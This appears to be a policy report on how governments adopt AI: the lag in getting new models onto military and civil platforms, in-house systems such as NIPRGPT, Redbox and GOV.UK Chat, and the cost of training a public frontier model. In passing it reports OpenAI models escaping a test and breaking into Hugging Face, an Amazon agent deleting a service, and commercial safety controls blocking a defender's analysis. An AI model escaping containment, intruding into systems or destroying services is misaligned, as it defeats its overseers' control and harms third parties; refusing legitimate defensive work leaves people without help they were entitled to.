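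A government negotiates the contract and builds the environment once, then makes smaller revisions later. But each new version needs testing, any required review of significant changes, and, on air-gapped networks, installation by hand. Users then have to check that their saved prompts and automated tasks still work, since a new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

The table probably makes government systems look more current than they are. Companies publicise quick deliveries but are unlikely to issue a press release about a classified system that spent a year on an old model. Nobody can work out Maven's lag, because Michael didn't say which versions of ChatGPT its users had. The table also measures lag from public release, which leaves out the time when a company uses a model only internally. But a few officials may see a model early. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to selected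 partners in late June, and this testing included "engagement with the U.S. government".

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 requires suppliers to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Konrad Defense, an unofficial website. None of the military or classified cases in the table meets that target, though Microsoft missed it by only five days and had begun its work before Hegseth issued the strategy.

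### What a lag costs in capability

A six-month lag would matter little if models improved slowly. One way to estimate its cost is to look at the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a skilled person. If this length doubles every T months, a lag of L months leaves a gap of

2^(L/T)

between the newest model and the older one. Suppose that T is four months and the newest model can complete tasks that take a person eight hours. A model six months behind would manage tasks of a little under three hours, because 2^(6/4) is about 2.8.

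Estimates of T vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put it at about seven months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, a research group that measures task length, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. But by May 2026, METR was warning that its task set couldn't give reliable results above 16 hours, a level the best models had begun to reach. The table gives the gap for three doubling times.

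| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |

The choice of doubling time makes little difference to the estimated gap for a two-month lag, but it changes the estimate almost fivefold for a one-year lag. Any precise claim about how far a year-old government model has fallen behind is therefore doubtful.

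The formula also assumes smooth progress, while companies release models in steps. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 about four months after GPT-5.4. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, commercial customers on 31 August had a model that could handle tasks about twice as long as GenAI.mil's could. The six-month lag implies a larger gap, of 2.8 times. Nine days later OpenAI was letting commercial customers use GPT-6 Astra for harder questions in its voice service, which widened the gap although nothing on GenAI.mil had changed.

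These ratios describe long technical tasks, and much office work doesn't need a model that can work alone for hours. The Pentagon told Congress in May that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The department said such an order traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The comparison is the department's own, but it suggests that a lagging model can still save a lot of work.

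The lag also grows after a model is installed. If each model is d months old when it goes live and the government replaces it every r months, the lag rises from d to d + r just before each replacement and averages d + r/2. If Google's eight weeks were typical and GenAI.mil received a new Gemini every three months, its users would be three and a half months behind on average and five at worst.

A department that takes six months to bring in each model, and does so once a year, has an average lag of 12 months and a peak of 18. With a four-month doubling time, the gap is eightfold at the average lag and almost 23-fold at the peak. The department could reduce the average lag to seven months either by cutting the six-month delay to one month or by refreshing every two months instead of every twelve. The peak lag would fall to 13 months with the shorter delay and to eight with more frequent refreshes.

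More frequent refreshes, however, create more work for reviewers. If each review still takes six months and a new model arrives every two months, officials must review three models at once. A government that wants to stay within a few months of the frontier will probably need both shorter reviews and more of them.

### The feature gap

Government users may also lack features that commercial users have. In September 2026 an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that they got as much work done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official complained of having no API (a connection that lets other software use the model), no way to build agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf) and no AI in their inbox.

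This account comes from one anonymous official, who didn't describe a particular task or claim to have timed one. GenAI.mil doesn't offer Claude, so the comparison also mixes differences between companies' models with differences in features.

The claim about agents conflicts with other evidence. Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, announced in *Gemini for Government* that Google had added a tool called Agent Designer to GenAI.mil on 10 March. *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that users had built more than 103,000 agents with it by mid-April. Popular ones drafted after-action reports or estimated what an operation would require.

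Users had run these agents only about 11 times each on average, or 1.1 million times in total, and a few popular agents probably accounted for much of that. The current rate was about 180,000 sessions a week, or roughly one for every seven of the platform's more than 1.3 million active users.

Silas Schaeffer, a contractor at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, describes the limits of GenAI.mil's agents in *Improved but incomplete*, a DefenseScoop opinion piece written after Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the platform. An agent he built prepared a news brief every morning but couldn't email it to him or his team. Agents could draw only on public sources and uploaded files, so they couldn't access email or SharePoint, where many offices keep their documents. He confirms that the platform had an API but reports that connections to other software often failed. The platform also couldn't produce a downloadable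 spreadsheet or remember earlier conversations.

Schaeffer's account helps explain the official's complaint. Someone used to commercial agents might not consider a chatbot with saved instructions to be an agent, or consider an unreliable connection to be access. The twelvefold figure remains an impression, but two users have independently complained that GenAI.mil isn't connected to the email they use every day.

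In June, the Pentagon began moving the data from GAMECHANGER, its search tool for defence policy, into GenAI.mil, according to CDAO (2026). This gives staff something a commercial chatbot can't offer. But commercial products are changing too. In September, OpenAI gave its business customers ChatGPT inside Microsoft Word, Slack and Teams, along with shared tasks that run on a schedule. These are close to the connections Schaeffer wanted.

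A separate government version can also preserve features that its supplier is abandoning. Custom GPTs, chatbots that users set up with their own instructions, were one of ChatGPT Mil's main functions at launch. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it planned to retire them for commercial business customers. On 26 October it stopped those customers from creating new ones, except in FedRAMP workspaces. The notice doesn't mention ChatGPT Mil. If the Pentagon keeps the feature, someone will have to maintain it for a shrinking group of users. If the Pentagon drops it too, its staff will have to rebuild whatever they have made with it.

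### Faster approval and its risks

The quickest way to shorten the lag is to approve a service once and let the supplier change the model inside it. OpenAI got ChatGPT Enterprise and its API authorised through FedRAMP 20x, a newer route that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. Because of that approval, the lag for GPT-5.6 was one day.

Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, told Nextgov/FCW that Google serves commercial and government customers on the same infrastructure and separates government users through software instead of housing them in separate data centres. She said this lets Google accredit commercial products faster than its competitors, though she was promoting her company's cloud. DISA's rule for level 5 calls for separate machines, which a supplier may be able to provide inside a shared building. Sharing infrastructure can't work for an air-gapped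 network.

An earlier product, ChatGPT Gov, instead let agencies run GPT-4o in their own Microsoft cloud. OpenAI expected this to speed up approval because agencies could manage their own security requirements, but it also left them with more of the work.

When a supplier can change the model without a new review, the government relies on the supplier's own testing, which might be a problem. For example, federal customers gained access to GPT-5.6 on 10 July. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had carried it out after escaping from a test. The models were tested with loosened safety limits, so the incident isn't evidence that the federal version would behave the same way. But a model escaping its environment is one of the dangers the NSA looks for before a product joins GenAI.mil,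 and the FedRAMP route had given federal users access to this model within a day.

Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, responded on 23 July by criticising lax security among AI developers. He told companies with such practices, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". Excluding a company is a strong sanction, but he can do it only after someone has discovered the problem.

Agents add to the risk because people with no programming experience can build them. Sceptics cited by Breaking Defense point to an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a software service to start again, causing a 13-hour outage. The Pentagon says its agents operate within defined boundaries and that a test team evaluates their safety. Some of the limits that frustrate Schaeffer also reduce the damage an agent can do. For example, an agent that can't send email can't send a sensitive document to the wrong person. He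 suggests that the platform's lack of memory may be a security measure.

Officials who favour speed reply that waiting is dangerous too. Andrew Mapes, a senior official at CDAO, argued that the military can't wait five or ten years to adopt new technology while its adversaries advance. Ondrejka makes a similar argument about cyber defence, where attackers use any tool they can steal or download while defenders wait for authorisation and procurement. He adds that a current model doesn't help if it refuses the work. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, the safety controls on commercial models blocked the analysis because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

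Google's preview on GenAI.mil is a compromise between fully reviewing every model and reviewing none. Some users can try a new version on real work for a few weeks while the older one remains available to everyone else. This adds to the lag, but it gives officials a chance to find faults before millions of people depend on the model. It works best for catching failures that users notice, such as a badly formatted report, and would be much less likely to reveal a hidden security weakness.

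## What happened when governments built their own systems?

Governments can build their own AI systems when they consider commercial ones too slow to arrive or too risky for their data. The US Air Force, the US Army and several British departments have done so since 2023. In the best-documented cases, officials wrote software around a model that a company had trained. The two largest general-purpose government chatbots closed when commercial equivalents reached the same users, but some narrower tools remained in use.

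### NIPRGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the Pentagon's unclassified network, in June 2024. As commercial chatbots spread, leaders wanted to provide an approved tool before troops put sensitive data into public ones. More than 80,000 people in the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon eventually used it.

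NIPRGPT used customised versions of publicly available models, and the laboratory did not train a frontier model for it. The models reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, though the Air Force never disclosed which ones it used. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, a spokesperson describes the platform as commercial tools that industry and the laboratory integrated together. The government's main contribution was a secure setting for using those tools.

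According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), NIPRGPT was authorized to operate at Impact Level 5, and a certified military team had attacked its infrastructure and models to look for weaknesses. The Army still blocked it from its own networks in April 2025, citing cybersecurity and data governance.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, Army technology official Gabriel Chiulli described the block as part of a move from experiments to full use, for which the Army wanted firmer rules. He mentioned no particular flaw in NIPRGPT. The Army also had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, so it had less need of the Air Force's. Whatever the Army's motive, the episode shows that one part of a government department may not accept a system that another part built.

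Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money by building NIPRGPT when they already sold such a product. Nextgov's *AI.gov* (2025), an opinion piece, criticized a planned chatbot for civilian agencies on the same grounds and argued that federal buying rules require agencies to choose commercial products. Those rules apply when a commercial product meets the agency's needs, so the argument depends on what was available at the time. GenAI.mil did not open until 18 months after NIPRGPT.

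The Air Force shut down NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025, when the system's contract ended, soon after GenAI.mil opened. It had originally planned to close NIPRGPT during 2026. Users had about three weeks to move and no export tool. They would lose their chat histories and workspaces, and uploaded files would not transfer automatically. The Air Force acknowledged in a memo that GenAI.mil might not meet every need.

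The Air Force described NIPRGPT as a "pathfinder" whose usage data shaped the requirements for GenAI.mil, and as an experiment it probably succeeded. But government ownership did not protect staff who relied on it every day from losing it, because the government itself withdrew it. NSPM-11 later ordered agencies to prevent companies from cutting off AI that staff depend on.

### Redbox

Britain's Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team of government engineers, built Redbox for similar reasons. The Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT, and departments had no access to Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for Office software. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), civil servants had no language model they could use with documents marked "Official Sensitive" before Redbox. The BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer* reported that the long-term aim was to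 give Redbox to every civil servant.

Redbox, which ran on Amazon's cloud, let users upload documents, choose a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and ask for a summary or a redraft. The engineers put "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the models because they had found that detailed built-in instructions helped with some tasks but produced confusing answers in too many others. The thin design made it easy to offer several companies' models, but it left Redbox with few features that commercial chatbots lacked.

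By February 2025, 2,000 people in three departments were using Redbox, and about 150 more joined each week. *Insights*, i.AI's archive of blogs and evaluations, reports an eventual total of more than 6,000 users. In October 2025 the team announced that it was closing Redbox in a post about the lessons of building it, and it retired the code in December.

Think Digital Partners' *Why the UK government must harness private sector AI innovation* (2026) reports that Redbox closed because private companies' equivalent tools outperformed it. The article argues for buying from companies, but the minister responsible, Ian Murray, gave a similar reason. He told a parliamentary committee that several of the government's internal pilots had been "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise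 legacy tech overhaul* (2026). He also wanted to move scarce engineers to other problems, such as social housing and education.

Neither statement includes a test of Redbox against its replacements. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) gave Copilot, the commercial alternative, to 1,000 staff and found that it saved most of them time, especially on written work, but that some tasks took longer. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. The government had built Redbox because staff had no approved alternative, so that reason would have disappeared once they had one, even if it was no better than Redbox.

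### Tools for particular jobs

DBT copied Redbox's open-source code in 2024 and had it running within a month. Its engineers then developed it separately, adding features such as document comparison and links to internal databases. By the time i.AI retired the original, the two had little in common. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that DBT renamed its version DBT Assist because users kept expecting the central government's product.

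DBT Assist offers a menu of tools instead of an empty chat box. One checks the argument and evidence in a draft submission to a minister, and a policy adviser told the team that this saved documents from being sent back for corrections. Another retrieves information about companies from the department's databases. The developers were also working on a tool to find precedents for trade negotiations. These jobs depend on records and conventions that a general chatbot doesn't have.

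The department still depended on companies for the models. In early 2025, according to DBT, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote all the answers and Amazon's Titan model indexed the documents. DBT considered Claude 3 Sonnet the best model available to it through Amazon at the time, although Anthropic had released a stronger successor in June 2024. Building the surrounding software had not removed the department's lag in getting newer models. Some of the developers and data scientists were contractors, though contractors made up less than half of the team.

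DBT Assist's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because the trial had only about 200 users, with 50 active on a typical day. DBT (2026) published its evaluation in September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. The trial also tested the earlier Redbox version, before the team rebuilt the product around specialised tools.

Murray's letter also announced the closure of three tools with narrower purposes than Redbox: Parlex, which searched parliamentary debates; Caddy, which helped advisers at the charity Citizens Advice; and Medguard, which supported pharmacists. He kept Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and Extract, which turns old planning documents into digital records.

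The two surviving tools, Consult and Extract, save a lot of labour on work the state has to do anyway. In one test, 125 reviewers checked Consult's sorting of more than 85,000 responses about disability benefits. They left its themes unchanged 73% of the time and needed 19 seconds for each response. i.AI estimates that Extract halves the time councils spend creating digital planning records, but its evaluators concluded that a person must still check and correct the output.

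Consult also used commercial models. *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears about reliance*, a news report from June 2025, cites a freedom-of-information answer showing that Consult and Parlex both used OpenAI's GPT models. One tool survived and the other closed, so the choice of model can't explain the difference.

Claims about savings from such tools should be treated with caution. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025) reports that more than 5,800 government communicators use another in-house tool, also called Assist, and save an average of three hours a week, worth over £7.5 million a year. If all 5,800 saved three hours in each of 45 working weeks, they would save about 780,000 hours a year, which values each hour at less than £10. That is well below what a communications officer costs, so the £7.5 million figure must be based on fewer people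 or on heavily discounted estimates of the time they save.

The UK's Government Digital Service found in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) that departments building in-house kept doing similar work in parallel and that few pilots grew easily into large services. It now plans fewer, larger projects. A company that sells one product to many departments avoids some of this duplication.

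### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat is the most technically ambitious of the British systems. It answers the public's questions about topics such as tax, benefits and visas, using only the guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. GDS built the first prototype in July 2023 and released the service to users of its phone app in spring 2026. More than 7,800 people had used it by mid-May, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Hargrove, 2026).

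The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that software finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how this works:

- GDS splits web pages into sections and keeps their headings, so that each passage makes sense alone. Amazon's Titan model turns the text into numbers that represent its meaning.
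- When someone asks a question, the system finds passages with a similar meaning. It then ranks them using weights that GDS staff worked out for each type of document, so that current guidance comes before an old press release.
- A router decides whether the message is a greeting, a request for personal advice or a question the guidance can answer. The language model makes this choice from a list of options that GDS wrote.
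- Anthropic's Claude writes the answer from the selected passages. Separate safeguards block inappropriate questions and check the answer before the user sees it.

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%, cutting the share of inaccurate answers by almost three-fifths. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) credits both the team's data scientists and advances in the underlying models, without saying how much each contributed.

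Separating the effect of the new software from that of the new model would show how much of the improvement GDS could have achieved without new commercial models. GDS could measure the two effects by testing the old and new software with both the old and new models on the same questions. The effects may not add up to the total improvement, because a stronger model may also make better use of well-chosen passages.

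Some evidence suggests that the government's own work contributed to Chat's performance. GDS found that its changes to instructions and data formats significantly improved accuracy. It also reports that Chat beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it doesn't name the assistants or give their scores. Those assistants presumably run on strong models too, so Chat's advantage, if real, probably comes from its search system and narrow focus.

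Other evidence suggests that the models also contributed. GDS tested open-source alternatives but chose a commercial model because it gave the most accurate answers at an acceptable speed. The team accepted an average wait of 10.7 seconds because the newest frontier models were more powerful but slower. Even the router, which GDS designed, relies on the commercial model to make its decisions. The two contributions can't be separated exactly using the published figures, but neither looks negligible.

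The 90% figure also leaves out questions that Chat declines to answer. Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, so if the accuracy score covers only those, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. Users seem to have noticed the improvement less than the testers did. Nearly 70% of people found the 2023 prototype useful, compared with 73% in the app pilot, though the later survey had only 45 responses.

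GDS designed the system so that it can swap in a better model when one appears, which reduces its dependence on any one company, but it still works with companies. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic engineers would work alongside civil servants on another GOV.UK assistant, initially for jobseekers. The engineers were to teach the government enough to maintain the assistant, according to City AM's *Whitehall leans on AI to fix failing public services*.

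### The layer governments left to companies

The table sets out who supplied what in each system.

| System | Built by government | Taken from companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Secure platform, with contractors | Models, reportedly including Gemini and Claude | Closed December 2025 |
| Redbox | Chat interface and document handling | GPT, Claude and Gemini; Amazon's cloud | Closed December 2025 |
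| DBT Assist | Specialised tools and links to internal data | Claude and Titan in the trial; Amazon's cloud; some developers | Still in use in February 2026 |
| Consult | Software for sorting responses and human review | OpenAI's GPT, as of 2025 | Continuing |
| GOV.UK Chat | Ranking, routing options, instructions, safeguards and tests | Claude, Titan and Amazon's cloud | Public since spring 2026 |

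The closures show that a general chat interface is hard to sustain when companies are selling the same thing. The surviving tools contain something a company would struggle to supply, such as the department's own records or detailed knowledge of official guidance. None of these teams tried to train a frontier model, so the closures are not evidence that governments failed at it.

### Older attempts to stay separate

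Governments have tried before to keep their own versions of commercial technology. The American cases cover chips, programming languages and computer networks, and in each one the commercial market eventually determined how the technology developed.

**Chips.** Tilton (1971), in *International Diffusion of Technology*, found that the American government bought all the integrated circuits produced in the country in 1962, but only 37% by 1968. As commercial demand grew, chip makers designed for other customers. The National Security Agency ran a small plant of its own at Fort Meade, but keeping a chip plant up to date became ever more expensive. In the early 2000s the Pentagon turned to the Trusted Foundry programme, under which IBM made sensitive chips in secure American factories.

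This gave the Pentagon modern chips without the cost of a modern plant, and it worked for about a decade. Then, in 2015, IBM sold its chip business to GlobalFoundries, which Abu Dhabi owned. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that year in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* that future access was uncertain. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced generation of chips, and the Pentagon couldn't make it continue.

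In the 1970s the Pentagon's software used hundreds of programming languages and dialects, which made it expensive to maintain. The Pentagon held a competition for a single replacement, and a team at the French company CII Honeywell Bull won with the language that became Ada. The Pentagon began requiring Ada in the 1980s, and Congress required it by law in 1990.

Ada was a good language for systems where errors could kill people, and aircraft makers still use it. But most commercial programmers learned other languages, so Ada had fewer tools and fewer programmers who knew it. In *Ada and Beyond* (1997), the National Research Council recommended that the Pentagon keep requiring Ada for certain weapons software and drop the requirement elsewhere. The Pentagon dropped it entirely that year.

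The Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP) was a federal standard for computer networks. From 1990, agencies buying new network products had to ask for ones that followed it. Suppliers offered few good GOSIP products, and the growing internet already ran on a rival set of rules, TCP/IP. The government dropped the requirement in 1995. The Pentagon had paid for the development of TCP/IP, so the government had more success funding research than mandating a standard.

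Defense Secretary William Perry responded to problems of this kind in June 1994 with a memorandum, *Specifications & Standards*, that told the armed forces to describe the performance they needed and to use commercial standards where possible. Programmes generally needed a waiver to impose a detailed military specification. Perry's main reason was that special military requirements cut the department off from the best commercial technology and raised its costs.

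### Where states stayed ahead

Cryptography, the science of codes, went differently for several decades. In *The History of Non-Secret Encryption*, James Ellis of the British signals agency GCHQ recounts showing in 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977 without knowing of the British work, which GCHQ kept secret until 1997.

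Intelligence agencies' lead in encryption shrank once banks and software companies needed it and universities began to study it. In 2000, after an open competition, the United States chose a design by two Belgian researchers as its new standard cipher. The National Security Agency approved that cipher for Top Secret information in 2003. Intelligence agencies may still know attacks that outsiders don't, but many people outside those agencies now work on encryption too.

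The government's lead in reconnaissance satellites also lasted for decades. Corona, a secret programme run by the CIA and the Air Force, first recovered film from orbit in August 1960. That one mission photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights, according to the CIA's official collection, *CORONA* (1995). Companies built most of the hardware (Lockheed the spacecraft, Itek the cameras), but the government paid for it and was the only customer. American companies could not sell images of comparable sharpness until the government began licensing such satellites in the 1990s.

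### Which conditions apply to AI

The two groups differ in who paid for the research, how much demand came from outside government and how quickly new products replaced old ones.

| Field | Main funder of research | Demand outside government | Pace of replacement | Separate state effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips since the 1970s | Companies | Very large | Every two or three years | Fell behind or relied on a supplier |
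| Programming languages | Pentagon for Ada; companies and universities for its rivals | Very large | Slow | Mandate ended |
| Computer networks, 1988–1995 | Pentagon for TCP/IP; companies and standards bodies for GOSIP's rules | Large and growing | A few years | Mandate ended |
| Cryptography until the 1970s | Governments | Small | Slow | Led |
| Reconnaissance satellites, 1960–1990s | Governments | Almost none | Several years | Led |

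Demand from outside government best matches how the cases turned out. Fast replacement can't explain Ada's decline, because programming languages last for decades. Nor does research funding explain why GOSIP failed, since agencies abandoned it for a technology the government had funded. But five cases are too few to be sure, and the conditions are connected. A large market gives companies money for research, which lets them replace their products faster.

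For frontier models, all three conditions favour the companies. Private firms fund most of the development. Government is a minor customer, as Anthropic's high stock market value after losing the Pentagon suggests. Models are replaced within months, faster than chips were. On this evidence, a separate government model would be more like a separate government chip plant than like Corona.

Governments are in a stronger position when they build the software around the model. Few other customers need to check a ministerial submission or sort 85,000 responses to a consultation, so companies have less reason to compete for the work. Much of this software also remains useful when the model changes. GDS, for example, can keep its ranking of official documents and its accuracy tests when it replaces one version of Claude with another. Intelligence agencies are in an even stronger position, because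 they hold secret data that no commercial developer can use without their permission.

The comparison with older technologies fails if companies stop selling their best models. When the Pentagon gave up Ada, it could hire programmers who worked in any commercial language, and agencies that abandoned GOSIP could buy TCP/IP products from many firms. But an AI company can keep its strongest model for itself. A government might then have reason to build a separate model, even at a large disadvantage, because the alternative would be an older commercial one.

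A state could also try to restore its lead by restricting the commercial market, as the United States did with high-resolution satellite images. Satellite companies had little private revenue to lose at the time. AI companies pay for much of their research with money from commercial sales and from investors who expect those sales to grow, so a government that restricted sales would have to replace that money or accept slower progress.

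## Could a government train its own frontier model?

A government that trained its own frontier models would not need a company to supply them. A rich state could afford the computing power, but it would find it harder to hire people who know how to train such a model, and harder still to repeat the work each time the companies moved ahead. The public projects with published figures have used a small fraction of the computing power behind the leading commercial models, and they have relied on companies for chips and software.

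### The case for public AI

In September 2024 Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, proposed that the United States build AI itself. *The National Security Case for Public AI* argues that the government should own and run some data centres and models alongside private ones. It also calls for regulating AI companies like public utilities.

They start from the view, common in both American parties, that national security depends on staying at the forefront of AI. They argue that relying only on companies is dangerous because the few firms that dominate the market can raise prices, make it hard to leave, or withhold a service when their owners dislike a policy. Their example is Elon Musk, whose control of the Starlink satellite network gave him influence over the war in Ukraine.

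Sitaraman and Pascal also argue that companies neglect unprofitable work, including research on AI safety. If a model turned out to be dangerous, they would prefer that public employees in a classified facility encountered it before engineers under commercial pressure to release it did. Officials who had built AI would be better at judging companies' bids.

As evidence that the government could do this, they cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. They don't estimate how many chips or how much money a frontier model would take.

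Much of this argument supports something cheaper than a frontier model. Officials could learn to judge bids by training a small model, and a public data centre could run existing models for medical researchers. But the claims about independence and safety hold only for a model close to the frontier. A supplier has little reason to fear a public alternative that can't do the same work, and researchers can't learn everything about a powerful model's dangers from a weaker one.

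Utility regulation might give the government some independence without a model of its own. Sitaraman and Pascal propose a rule that AI companies must serve all customers without favouritism. This would help against a company that singled out the government, but it might not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because a company that forbids the same uses to every customer is treating them equally.

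Many governments have started programmes that fit a loose definition of public AI. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, examined nine of them and found four approaches:

- **Outsourced provision:** the government obtains computing or models from companies. The American pilot of a National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing and software that companies mostly donate.
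- **Networked collaboration:** the government funds universities and research institutes, as Canada does.
- **State-corporate fusion:** the government works through companies it owns or influences, as in China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).
- **Public options:** the government builds and runs the system itself. Japan does this with a computing service that researchers and businesses can use.

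Only the last approach matches what Sitaraman and Pascal want, and the survey's examples of public models are modest, such as the UAE's Falcon, which serves Arabic speakers, and AuroraGPT, an American research assistant. Sitaraman and Parek acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether these models can compete with private ones in the long run. India's programme secured more than 18,000 chips, but the ten companies that bid to supply them will keep ownership. The survey is good evidence that governments want more control over AI, but it doesn't show that any of them can train a frontier model.

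### Objections from inside the industry

Lockwood, who worked in government supercomputing before moving to commercial AI infrastructure, replied to Sitaraman and Pascal in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He considers it "not tractable, full stop" for the government to compete with the largest companies in building frontier models. He thinks the government should work with them instead, much as the Department of Energy relies on contractors to run its laboratories and on computer makers to build its machines.

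Lockwood argues that the American government led in fields with no commercial market, such as moon landings and nuclear weapons, whereas AI already improves profitable products. This objection still holds, and the history of chips and spy satellites supports it.

He also asks what would happen to a public AI data centre if Congress failed to pass a budget. The question became more pressing in autumn 2025, when a lapse in funding shut much of the federal government for 43 days. If computing costs $2 per chip-hour, a machine with 100,000 chips would waste about $200 million if it stood idle that long. Congress could avoid this by paying for a training run in advance, but a later government could cancel the next run. Sitaraman and Parek note that Britain's new government cut funding for public computing after the 2024 election.

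Lockwood's doubts that relying on companies is dangerous have held up less well. He couldn't imagine a successful company withholding an important product over a political difference. As far as public accounts show, he has been right about sudden withdrawal. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that he underestimated how much a company would sacrifice to control how its model is used.

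He also denied that the industry was careless, and claimed that the facilities training frontier models were at least as secure as classified data centres. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. This is evidence against his view, but it doesn't show that a government laboratory would have contained the same models.

### Computing power

The length of a training run depends on how many operations it needs and how fast the machine can do them:

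days = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × 86,400)

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, an outside estimate for a 2025 model, would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips if each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. On 10,000 chips it would take about four years, by which time companies would have replaced their own models several times.

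The example run uses about 350 million chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, lists the costs of two models, both of which work out to $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the example run would cost about $700 million, though newer chips may cost more to rent.

This leaves out the experiments before the final run. According to an Epoch AI report that Lu and colleagues cite, a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. The example would then take 174 to 580 days on 100,000 chips and cost $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion. Staff, data and the computing needed to serve users would cost extra. A government that wanted to own the machine would also have to build the data centre and find the electricity first.

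The table applies the same assumptions to three public machines, supposing that each did nothing else.

| Machine | AI chips | Status | Time for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | Operating | About 1,350 days |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | Operating | About 600 days |
| Solstice, United States | 100,000 | Announced in October 2025 | 145 days or less |

Solstice's chips are faster than the example's, so it could finish training sooner. But the Department of Energy announced Solstice as a joint project with NVIDIA and Oracle, and scientists will want to use it for other research. A government that dedicated it to one language model for half a year would have to turn those scientists away.

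Public budgets for AI are far smaller than the largest technology companies' spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware. The Department of Energy's $455 million budget request for FASST, an earlier plan to use its supercomputers and data for AI, equals about five and a half hours of that spending. Britain's initial £500 million investment in its AI Research Resource equals about eight hours.

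A state wouldn't have to match the $725 billion, because much of it pays for serving customers and for ordinary cloud computing. Even at $2.8 billion, the example training run would cost less than half of one per cent of that. Lockwood calls parallel frontier training "really expensive, even by government standards", but the United States could afford one run of this size. Cost is a more serious objection if the government has to keep paying for larger runs.

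### Running a large training job

Lockwood wrote that he would love to see a leading government supercomputer train a trillion-parameter model to completion. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights.) The Swiss made some progress toward this in 2025 with Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a training effort whose main campaign lasted about eight months. Pre-training ran from March to early August 2025 on up to 4,096 of Alps's chips, and the team released the model in September. Training used over 6 million chip-hours, worth about $12 million at $2 per chip-hour.

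The figures in their account also allow a check on the 40% assumption. A standard approximation is that training takes

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. Alps processed about 723 tokens per second on each chip, which works out at 3 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 30% of the chip's full speed. If the whole of Alps ran at that rate, the example would take almost five years.

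The Swiss reached this speed only after months of repairs. A flaw in NVIDIA's software for preparing programs to run on its chips rarely caused trouble in small tests but made large jobs almost certain to crash at the start. Other crashes came from a Linux flaw that had been fixed in 2022 but was still in the version approved for Alps. Other scientists' work slowed the shared storage, so the team moved the training data to faster drives. A storm also interrupted the supply of lake water that cools the machine.

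Faults that hardly matter on a few machines can stop a large job. During reinforcement learning, copies of the model running on the same computer sometimes tried to use the same communication channel and failed. The chance of this was about 0.6% at small scale but 78% on 256 computers. The team had to find and fix the error in the source code before long runs were practical.

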